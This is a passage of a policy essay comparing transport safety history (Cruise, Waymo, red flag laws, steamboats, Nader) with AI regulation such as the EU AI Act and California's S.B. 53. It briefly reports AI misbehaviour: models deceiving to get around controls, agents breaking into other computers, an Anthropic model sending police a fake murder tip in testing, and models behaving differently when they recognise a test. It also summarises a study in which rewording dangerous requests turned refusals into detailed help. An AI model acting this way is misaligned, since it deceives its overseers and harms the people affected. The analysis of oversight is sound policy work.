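3. The software wrongly concluded that something had hit the car from the side. Its programmed response was to pull over, so it drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath.

Another driver was at fault for the first impact, and a human driving the Cruise car might not have avoided the second. But a person who had just run somebody over probably would not have kept driving towards the kerb.

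Cruise met regulators the next day. A law firm Cruise later hired found that staff tried to play the full video for regulators but did not mention the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October.

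On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the vehicles were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars to change the software and lost its chief executive. It later paid settlements of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

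The fines were trivial for a company of that size, and losing the permits did it far more harm. Victorian railway companies similarly feared a delayed opening more than a critical report. NHTSA's reporting duty worked less well, because a company that knows more than the regulator can leave out the most important fact. In this case, the regulators found out within days because there was a video and several agencies were sharing information.

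Under sections of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that are not yet in force, giving the government misleading safety information, or failing to provide required information, will carry up to five years in prison. Senior managers who connive in the offence will also be guilty. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. In a case like Cruise's, the longer sentence would not apply to the first victim's injuries, because the company withheld the information after she was hurt, but it could apply if another car later dragged someone in the same way.

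### Waymo on the Old Kent Road, 27 June 2026

Waymo began testing its system on London's streets in April 2026, with trained staff behind the wheel. Late on 27 June, one of its cars pulled out of a queue on the Old Kent Road to turn right and hit an oncoming motorcycle. Many people treated a photograph of the scene as proof that driverless cars were dangerous.

O'Malley (2026), who writes the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, asked Waymo about the crash. The company said that an employee was driving manually, that the collision was at low speed, and that the motorcyclist could stand and walk and declined an ambulance. O'Malley understands that the software had been driving until the car stopped in traffic, and that the employee then switched the software off and pulled out. He concludes that the crash is evidence against human drivers.

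That is fair, but it relies on the company's word about which mode the car was in. Supervised testing also has its own risks, because a person who takes over has to judge a situation that the software has been handling. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a similar case in California, where a test driver took control to avoid a car and injured a motorcyclist. In April 2026 another Waymo in London, also under manual control, drove through police tape at a crime scene, according to the OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026).

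The collision on the Old Kent Road falls under ordinary British traffic law, and the person at the wheel is responsible like any other driver. Even if the whole Act were in force, the crash would not count as an infraction by the car, because the system was off. The new inspectors could still investigate if the car were an authorised model, since their powers cover incidents arising from the presence of such a vehicle, whether or not it is driving itself. In the United States, the company would have had to report the crash to NHTSA if the employee had switched the system off less than 30 seconds beforehand.

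### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Most of the published evidence concerns Waymo, which has driven by far the most driverless miles in the United States. The UK government cites two studies, and their main results are as follows:

| Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **56.7 million, to January 2025** | Crashes with serious injuries | 85% |
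| | Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% |
| | Crashes that injured cyclists | 82% |
| | Crashes that injured motorcyclists | 82% |
| **25.3 million** | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |

Waymo's researchers carried out the first study, which passed peer review. They built the human benchmark from police records of crashes in the cities where Waymo operates. They left out motorways, which its passenger service did not use at the time, and allowed for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the second study with Waymo, using Waymo's data and claims against human drivers in the same areas.

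The two methods have different weaknesses. The first counts a crash even if the Waymo was standing at a red light, as in Scottsdale, which makes the system look worse than it is. Insurance claims are better evidence of who was responsible, but companies and claimants can settle privately. Both methods point to a large reduction, which is reassuring. In April 2026 Waymo (2026) put the reduction at 92 per cent, based on 170 million miles.

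Waymo has an interest in the result, which is based on a small number of serious crashes. Its cars had 2, and human drivers would have had about 13. That is an 85 per cent reduction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 99 per cent. Even a 39 per cent reduction would be a substantial improvement.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths in 170 million miles is about 1.9. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 15 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet's rate was below average would take about 270 million miles with no deaths. City streets have fewer deaths per mile than fast rural roads, so a fair comparison there would take even more miles.

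According to a London Assembly briefing, sceptics consider the comparisons misleading because they do not compare like with like. Waymo's cars are newer than most, and its service keeps to areas the company has mapped. The average human benchmark also includes the drunk and distracted drivers whom Britain's standard leaves out. If, for illustration, such people did 10 per cent of the driving and caused half of the serious crashes, an average crash rate of 100 would mean a rate of 50 ÷ 0.9, or about 56, for everyone else. A system with a rate of 15 would be 85 per cent better than average drivers but 73 per cent better than careful ones.

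None of this supports O'Malley's claim that "nobody is dying or getting hurt" on these services. In September 2026 a passenger reported a moderate injury after a car ran into the back of a stationary Waymo in Atlanta, according to The Machine Record. Injury rates also don't capture every problem, such as Waymos blocking streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, which KQED describes.

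The results also cover only Waymo's rides without a human driver. They would exclude the collision on the Old Kent Road, so they leave out part of the risk of developing the system. A company with a much worse system could not use them to show that its own cars were safe.

### Prove it first, or learn on the road?

The argument for introducing automated cars quickly is that they could prevent some of the deaths human drivers cause. If they did a tenth of American driving at half the death rate, they would prevent about 1,800 of the roughly 36,600 road deaths a year. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect systems could lead to many thousands of additional deaths, because cars even modestly safer than human drivers would prevent deaths while engineers improved them. The UK government makes a similar argument against setting its safety standard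 too high.

Others argue that a company should have to show that its system is safe before using it on public roads, as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. They object that pedestrians and motorcyclists have not agreed to take part in a test, and may be hurt if the system fails, while the company earns the fares. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her correctly, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

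Drug companies do test on people, though, starting with small numbers and with the patients' consent. Simulations and test tracks can rule out a bad system, but only a lot of driving on public roads can show how often a good one has serious crashes. Requiring full proof in advance would therefore amount to a ban. The argument about lost lives is also incomplete, because it assumes that the cars are safer, which the early driving is supposed to establish.

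The harm caused by excessive caution also depends on the size of the fleet. Delaying London's 15 cars by a year would cause almost no deaths directly, though it might delay the fleet's growth to thousands of cars. A mistake in a large fleet could injure many people before anyone corrected it. This favours letting a company add cars and remove safety drivers gradually, as its record improves, provided that regulators can see the full record and stop the service. California had such a system in 2023 and took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after the collision.

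## How the transport record is used in arguments about AI

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation often argue from the history of transport. Opponents of early AI rules often cite the British red flag law. Others cite the speed limit that Parliament abolished in 1930, the American steamboat laws or Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars. Each argument depends on an accurate account of what happened and a reason to think that AI resembles the old case in the way that matters, and some fail because they get the history wrong.

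### The red flag argument

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor and a member of Meta's board, made the comparison in a podcast interview, Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*. He placed the red flag laws in a long line of moral panics, along with those over bicycles, jazz, comic books and electric light. Combined with a claim he has made elsewhere, his argument is roughly this:

1. People greet every new technology with a panic, mainly because it threatens the status of those who did well under the old one.
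2. The red flag laws came out of such a panic, and they look ridiculous now.
3. The alarm about AI is another panic of the same kind.
4. Holding AI back delays medical advances and so costs lives.
5. Governments should therefore not slow AI down.

Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto, which John Q quotes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Pethokoukis asked him to defend this claim in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. Andreessen answered that when a treatment never arrives, the resulting deaths are as serious as shootings, even though nobody sees them. He accepts that people may use AI to do harm, for example by designing pathogens, but wants to counter this with defences built by AI, such as better vaccines.

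The history doesn't fit the claim that the 1865 flag rule came from panic. Members of Parliament who debated it talked about horses, narrow lanes and how many yards ahead of the engine a man should walk. The bill came from supporters of the engines, who wanted to end the daytime bans.

Andreessen's list also leaves out alarms that proved justified. People were afraid of steamboats, and boiler explosions killed hundreds of people. Even the motor vehicle is an awkward example. Victorians were wrong to focus on road engines frightening horses, but they hardly exaggerated the danger, since by the 1930s motor vehicles were killing thousands of people a year in Britain.

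He is right that delay can cause deaths, but one of the clearest cases in the transport record involves the delay of a safety rule. The American requirement for airbags or automatic belts took about two decades to arrive.

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, makes a more careful case in AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025). She starts from *attribute substitution*, a bias that Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. Faced with a hard question, people answer an easier one without noticing. Howell argues that lawmakers did this with road engines. They knew about runaway horses, so they regulated the engine as if it might bolt. By her account, the law failed in three ways:

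- *Lost benefits.* Nobody could travel faster than a person on foot.
- *The wrong danger.* An engine has no will of its own, so it was much less likely than a horse to escape its driver's control.
- *False security.* People relied on the man with the flag and never learned to watch out for fast vehicles, so many more of them came to harm after repeal.

She expects the same failures if lawmakers regulate ChatGPT and similar systems on the basis of older data-analysis tools, which are easier to predict.

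The law certainly deprived people of fast steam carriages, though it can have delayed petrol cars by ten years at most. Howell's account of the danger is less accurate, because the man walked ahead mainly to stop other people's horses from bolting, and even an engine under perfect control can frighten a horse.

Howell gives no figures for the harm after repeal. Britain had very few cars before then, so hardly anyone could have formed habits around slow ones, although people did know slow traction engines. Injuries were bound to rise as cars became more common and faster. To show that false security played a part, she would need figures for injuries per car or per mile.

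*Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), an earlier article by Howell for AEI, treats the flag as an example of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should proceed carefully with an innovation until it knows more. Howell points out that precautions address the dangers people already know about. Those did not include carbon emissions, which she suggests were the car's gravest danger. Her point is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't justify ignoring the known dangers.

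Attribute substitution describes what happened in the 1890s. A law written for 14-ton engines also covered light two-seaters because it defined a locomotive as any vehicle not powered by an animal. Anyone who drafts a legal definition of AI could make the same mistake. People who argue from precedent are open to the same bias, since they may answer the much easier question of whether the red flag law was silly instead of the hard question of how to regulate AI.

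### Driverless cars and the cost of delay

In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by R Street, another free-market think tank, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer also argue that delay does harm, though they don't use the red flag as an example. They say that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and that Congress could have spread them sooner by passing two bills in 2017. They put the number of deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024 at more than 278,000. They admit that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but say that earlier adoption would have saved many lives. They call the victims of excessive caution an "invisible graveyard". They conclude that Congress should stop states from regulating the development of AI, meaning the training, evaluation and launch of leading models.

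Driverless cars could probably have prevented far fewer deaths than the figure of 278,000 suggests. If they had done 1 per cent of American driving throughout those seven years, at half the usual death rate, they would have prevented about 1,400 deaths. To do so, they would have had to drive some 33 billion miles a year, nearly 200 times the total that Waymo had driven without a human driver by April 2026.

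The argument also applies later evidence to an earlier decision. Waymo's good safety figures come mostly from the 2020s. In March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, nobody could have shown that driverless cars in general were safer than human drivers. Waymo also did not have to wait for Congress to raise the limit on exemptions, because it put its system into ordinary cars with steering wheels. A more modest claim is that clearer federal law might have encouraged other companies.

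Frazier and Thierer count over 1,500 pending AI proposals across the country and fear that conflicting state laws will hold back a national market. Conflicting rules do cause problems, as American drivers found when a green light meant stop on one street and go on another, but cities solved that problem by agreeing on a common rule. R Street also wants a national framework, but if Congress barred state rules on AI development before writing its own, developers would have neither state nor federal rules on it to follow.

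### Quiggin's reply

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, answers Andreessen with another part of the same history:

1. The red flag law was meant for traction engines, and Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, before there were any petrol cars.
2. The costly mistake came later, when Parliament scrapped a speed limit that wealthy motorists were ignoring.
3. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them walking or cycling, when barely a tenth of households owned a car.
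4. Britain brought in a new limit in 1935 and enforced it, and deaths fell by more than a tenth in the first year.
5. AI policy should therefore give special weight to people harmed by technologies they did not choose, and disregard the advocacy of those who profit.

His dates for the red flag are right, but the case against abolishing the speed limit is weaker than it looks. Hardly any drivers had obeyed the limit, and deaths in 1934 were less than 1 per cent higher than in 1930, its last year. The figures are better evidence that limits need enforcing than that abolishing this one was a mistake.

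The point about who was harmed is stronger. Car owners got most of the benefit, while people outside the cars suffered most of the deaths. AI follows this pattern for some harms but not others. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot chose to ask it, but a patient whom a hospital's software ranks too low on a list had no choice about its use.

Quiggin's advice to disregard interested parties goes too far. A financial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. The railway directors of 1886 had an interest in avoiding expense, but Parliament was right to accept part of their side's argument about poor rural lines.

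Quiggin also notes that British road deaths per kilometre have fallen by about 99 per cent after decades of safety measures, while motor vehicles have become essential to daily life. This is good evidence that a technology with millions of customers can remain widely used under strict rules. It is less useful for judging rules imposed before a technology has any customers, like those the inventor Edward Butler faced in the 1880s.

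### Steamboats, red flags and a Californian bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to assess the risks and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Some arguments from history accept the need for AI laws and object only to how this one was designed:

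1. The steamboat Act of 1838 did not define a safe boiler and left the decision to scattered local inspectors, so disasters continued.
2. The Act of 1852 was specific, but the system had no central agency until 1871.
3. The red flag law imposed the same limits on heavy engines and light cars, and cost Britain its early lead in motoring.
4. S.B. 1047 left technical details to a state agency and a new board, and relied on fixed thresholds that technology would soon overtake.
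5. It would therefore have repeated the old mistakes. A good AI law needs precise rules, one expert regulator and a way to adapt.

The argument's account of steamboats is fairly accurate, although boilers were already getting safer per person-mile before the laws took effect. Its comparison with the bill is less convincing, because in 1838 each inspector decided alone what "safe" meant. A single state agency with an expert board would have been closer to the Steamboat Inspection Service of 1871, which the argument recommends.

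The recommendations also conflict with each other. Congress wrote the thickness and pressure of a standard boiler into the 1852 Act, which made the rule clear but meant that only Congress could change it. A law that leaves the details to an agency is easier to update but vaguer when it passes. Britain's railway Act of 1889 left much to the Board of Trade, which used that discretion to get the lines that had held out longest equipped.

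The red flag part of the argument is mostly wrong, because Britain's lag in motoring had other causes and outlasted the law. The law did define vehicles too broadly. Parliament corrected this in 1896 with another simple threshold, creating a separate class for vehicles under three tons.

S.B. 1047 had nearly the opposite problem to the 1865 law, whose wording came to cover machines that its drafters had never imagined. The bill would gradually have stopped covering some of the models it was written to regulate. A model had to pass both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and computing was getting cheaper. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. If the cost fell at a steady rate, it would drop below $100 million after about 16 months,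 and a model of exactly that size would then escape the law. The largest projects would probably still have passed both thresholds. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous.

### The argument from Nader

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, take their title from Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into two groups. Their argument has these steps:

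1. The car industry explained crashes as the fault of individual drivers, and Nader showed that responsibility was spread much more widely.
2. AI developers also concentrate on parts they can isolate, such as a model's benchmark scores, its training to behave well and the filters around it.
3. Accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.
4. Safety therefore belongs to the whole system in use, including the company's incentives and the people who operate the technology.

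One example is a model for choosing which American patients should get extra care. It judged how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Its developers had been worried about bias, but the model still underestimated Black patients' needs, because they spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions. Testing how accurately it predicted costs could not have revealed the problem.

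Early airbags, which passed their crash test and then killed children, failed in a similar way.

Kroll and colleagues also object to blaming the operator. Prosecutors charged the safety driver in the Uber crash with negligent homicide, although the software had failed to recognise the victim. The paper uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when the larger system fails, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Nader made much the same complaint about campaigns against careless drivers.

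His remedy, though, was to improve the product. The 1966 Act led to standards for belts, steering columns and other parts, which did a lot of good. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology and belt use account for about half of the fall in risk. The record therefore supports work on the parts about as strongly as work on the rest of the system. Kroll and colleagues agree that reliable parts are necessary, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

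The paper goes further when it rejects questions about risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future systems, on the grounds that they distract from real ones. The comparison with Nader doesn't support this. Nader could point to some 49,000 deaths a year, but a danger that has not yet caused harm leaves no such record, whether or not it is real. By the paper's own definition, safety engineers look for hazardous conditions before any loss has happened.

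### How AI differs from a car

The history of road safety, even if told correctly, may not apply to AI. A car has one main purpose, so a regulator can crash it into a barrier and measure the result. The same AI model may write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and no single test covers all of these. AI is more like the steam engine, which also had many uses. Lawmakers regulated steamboats, railways, road engines and factory boilers separately, which let them fit each rule to its setting. But Britain did not pass its Act on boiler explosions until 1882.

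Road deaths are also local and fairly easy to count and compare with the distance driven. AI has no agreed unit of use comparable to the mile, and the health-care model caused harm without anything that looked like an accident. This difference is partly due to the laws and effort that went into counting road deaths, which Britain did not count nationally until 40 years after Benz's patent. The possible size of a single disaster is a harder problem. Congress could still learn from a disaster as bad as the *Sultana*, but some of the harms people fear from AI would be so large that there might be no chance to correct the mistake afterwards.

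Software spreads almost at once, whereas changes to vehicles take years. Rear cameras took most of a decade to spread across new American models, and many older cars without one stayed on the road after that. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to a popular security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. A company can send out a correction just as fast, as Waymo does, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies.

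The contrast in adoption is just as large. The car figures below come from the National Motor Museum and John Q, and the ChatGPT figures come from Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025).

| | Cars in Britain | ChatGPT worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Benz's patent, 1886 | Release, November 2022 |
| **Early use** | 14 or 15 cars, end of 1895 | 100 million weekly users, 2023 |
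| **About one in ten** | Households with a car, 1934 | People using it weekly, October 2025 |
| **Time taken** | 48 years | Under 3 years |

In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total. The comparison favors ChatGPT, because buying a car is a much bigger step than opening a free website, and because ChatGPT relied on phones and networks that had taken decades to build. American families also took to cars sooner than British ones. But these differences would not account for a gap of 45 years.

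### Does speed favour early rules?

A supporter of early rules can reply that rapid adoption makes them more urgent. Britain had 51,000 cars at the start of 1905 and 88,600 sixteen months later. At that rate, the number of cars would grow to about 2.3 times its starting level if Parliament took two years to pass a law. ChatGPT's weekly users increased eightfold in roughly two years. A mistake in a popular AI system can therefore reach far more people while lawmakers are still debating, and they have less time to act while the technology is still easy to change.

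Others respond that rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date sooner. Thirty years passed between the red flag law and the first bill to exempt light vehicles from it, while the cost threshold in S.B. 1047 might have begun to fail in less than two years.

How much the pace of technical change matters depends on the rule. A numerical threshold or a prescribed method becomes outdated as the technology changes, but the power to investigate accidents that railway inspectors gained in 1871 worked equally well for every type of brake. Rapid change is a good reason to create such powers early and to make technical limits easy to revise. It also makes inspectors' work harder, because they have to keep up with the technology.

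### Choosing a precedent

People can usually find a precedent for a conclusion they already hold. Britain's experience from 1865 to 1896 appears to show that rules do harm, while its experience from 1930 to 1935 appears to show the harm of going without them. Neither Andreessen nor Quiggin gives much reason to think that his period is the better guide to AI.

The same problem affects comparisons with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and some of them draw different lessons from the same events. After the Second World War, American officials proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the resulting Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues treat the failure as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead, while Emery-Xu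 and colleagues revive the idea of international control as a possible model for AI.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful without supplying a template. It can provide concepts, show what won't work and make ambitious proposals thinkable. Differences can be instructive too. Scholars who explain why an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would struggle with AI learn that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

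That is reasonable, but a comparison that teaches something whether or not it fits cannot count as evidence for a particular policy. The review also left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations, so its sample leans towards people who found the analogy useful. Hatz does report that scholars acknowledge they cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise, that the record may be biased, and that a single case proves little. She cites Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, among those who warn against overstated conclusions.

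People who compare AI to cars tend to assume that its harms will be frequent, limited and correctable, while those who compare it to nuclear weapons assume that a single failure could be catastrophic. The history of cars or nuclear weapons can't show which assumption is right.

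## Which transport safeguards AI law has adopted

Legislators have adopted some transport safeguards for AI without waiting for agreement on the right comparison. European and Californian laws require some AI companies to report accidents, and Europe also requires them to mark AI-generated images and text. Other transport rules, such as licences for the people in control, have only been proposed for AI.

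### The main laws and their dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets different duties for different uses of AI. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. It gives exam marking, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of "high-risk" uses, which must meet stricter requirements. Separate rules cover *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT.

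In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The current dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025):

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Marks on AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Marks on AI-generated content, older systems | 2 December 2026 |
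| High-risk uses such as exam marking | 2 December 2027 (16 months late) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 (12 months late) |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows an official European standard. According to the European Parliament, the two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Without the delay, companies would have been in much the same position as the American steamboat inspectors of 1838, who had to certify boilers as "sound" without a definition of the word. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the EU has only bought itself time. The complaint is largely fair, since the Act's core requirements remain.

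A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Similarly, Victorian railway inspectors could delay the opening of a new line but could not require the same equipment on old ones. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch products before December 2027, but it may not protect them for long because software changes more often than railways do.

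California's S.B. 53, which followed the vetoed S.B. 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

Congress has passed no comparable federal law. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) were still urging Democrats at the start of December to legislate when the new Congress meets in January.

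### Accident reports

The AI rules on reporting accidents are the closest to their transport equivalents. The deadlines for high-risk systems come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*:

| | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, high-risk systems** | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| **EU, the most capable general-purpose models** | "Without undue delay" | No separate deadline |
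| **California, frontier models** | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but it has practically nothing to cover until December 2027, when the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start to apply.

The other two duties are in force. The European duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with sales of €10 billion. In California, a large developer that fails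 to report can be fined at most $1 million per violation.

The European definition of a serious incident, given in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California requires developers to report one type of near miss, in which a model uses deception to get around its controls. This applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

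Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wants a more general duty. He told the BBC in October 2026 that companies should have to write incident reports when AI agents "break loose" and get into other people's computer systems, and to tell the victims, as they already do after a data breach (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). Constantin also mentions that an Anthropic model sent police a fake murder tip during testing. A false tip that injured nobody would probably not be a serious incident under European law, and a duty written around break-ins might not cover it either.

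Smith has not always asked for legislation. In February he said that AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). The two statements concern different harms, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that he is selective about where he wants rules.

Reporting is harder for AI than for cars because the harm may not look like an accident. American companies must report a crash if the automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, whoever caused it. A European AI company has nothing to report until it recognises that its system probably contributed to some harm. The health-care model that underestimated Black patients' needs could have run for years without a report, because patients could not see that it had ranked them too low.

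The larger gap is in investigation, because after a serious incident under Article 73 the company investigates itself. It must assess the risk, correct the fault, cooperate with the authorities, and tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can start only once a country has set up its authority.

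The 2026 amendments strengthen the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For the AI systems it oversees, including those built into the largest online platforms, the office can demand information and inspect premises. A company that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover until it complies. The office must also publish its decisions against companies.

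But these are powers to enforce the law. Railway inspectors published the cause of an accident whether or not anybody had broken a rule, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act creates inspectors with a similar job. Neither the EU nor California has given anyone that job for AI. California's emergency services office, which receives the reports there, will publish anonymous summaries from 2027. Other developers may learn from these that something went wrong but not how to avoid it.

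### Tests before release

Smith called pre-release approval the most important of his proposals. He wants government evaluators to approve frontier models as officials approve passenger aircraft, which would amount to type approval for AI. He also wants an emergency brake on any AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices.

General-purpose models do not currently need such approval. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but not to get permission before releasing them. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, some of those systems, such as certain biometric ones, will need an outside check before sale. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review before release and deliberately avoided licensing. Fortune (2026) reports that critics still see something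 like a licensing regime without clear rules, partly because officials have used export controls against Anthropic.

The value of an approval depends on what the test can establish. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that AI tests establish much less than crash tests do. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and their argument runs as follows:

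1. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed.
2. Engineers can say this because they know the physics. At 50 km/h, for example, the car has only a quarter as much energy to absorb.
3. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models. They rely on billions of learned correlations, and researchers don't know which features of a question determine the answer.
4. A good score therefore cannot guarantee how a model will behave outside the benchmark.
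5. A regulator who approves models on their scores will certify some that are unsafe.

To test how stable the scores are, the researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark, on subjects such as drug smuggling. They wrote 20 versions of each, changing the wording and layout of the instructions but not the request itself. They gave every version to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 responses. Changes as small as using capital letters could turn a refusal into detailed help. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 points between versions, and for one by as much as 20.

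These were fairly small, openly available models, so the figures may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026. The experiment is still good evidence that a score based on a single wording can mislead.

However, crash tests are less reliable than the argument assumes. Early airbags passed a test at 30 mph but then killed children in minor crashes, so the inference in step 1 failed. The insurers' institute, IIHS, has also had to keep changing its frontal test because, Frazier explains, carmakers learned to do well on earlier versions and new features brought unexpected problems. Crash tests have worked well because researchers kept comparing them with what happened on the road.

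Testers can also make useful predictions without a complete theory. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism they don't fully understand, because trials have shown how often they work. If testers draw *n* requests at random from real use and the model handles all of them safely, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 requests, that limit is about one failure in a thousand. Trying each request in 20 wordings, as Stanovsky and colleagues did, is a better test than the original benchmark, and a regulator could require it.

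This reply works best for common failures in ordinary use. A model with a failure rate just under one in a thousand could still fail almost 1,000 times a day if it answers a million daily requests. Showing that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion requests would take three billion tests. People who want dangerous help also keep changing their wording until something works, so their requests aren't random. A model may also behave differently if it can recognise a test, as Volkswagen's diesel software did.

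Stanovsky and colleagues would stop relying on benchmarks. They propose warnings for lower-risk uses, and a human supervisor and audits of what the system does in practice for high-risk ones. The audits are a good idea, since the best evidence on self-driving cars also comes from the road. The human supervisor is harder to defend. The researchers suggest autonomous vehicles as a high-risk use, so the rule could take Waymo's driverless cars off the road despite their low rate of serious crashes. A supervisor may also stop paying attention, as in the fatal Uber crash, and the researchers worry about people approving a system's decisions without checking them.

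Tests that no law requires can still influence designers. In 2023 Frazier proposed an AI benchmarking consortium modelled on IIHS, which would keep revising its tests and publish the results. Insurers had reason to fund IIHS because they paid for crash damage. AI had no equivalent funders, so Frazier suggested, as one option, a trust funded by the largest AI companies. The consortium would then depend on money from the companies it was judging, unless they gave up control of the trust.

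### Marks on AI-generated content

The AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that systems launched since 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start and that older ones had until 2 December, so the duty is now fully in force.

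The Act sets a performance standard rather than prescribing a particular mark. The mark must be effective, reliable and compatible with other systems as far as is technically feasible. A company can record an image's origin in the file's metadata, but a screenshot does not carry that record over. The company can instead alter the pixels in a pattern too faint to see, which may survive copying but can be read only with the right detector.

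Codes of practice can fill in the details, but companies don't have to sign them. The European Union describes these codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a presumption that a company has complied with the law. American engineers agreed on the shapes and colours of road signs decades before the federal government made them compulsory, whereas Europe has made the marking of AI-generated content compulsory before anyone has agreed on a standard mark. China's rules have required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and a compulsory national standard sets out how to apply them.

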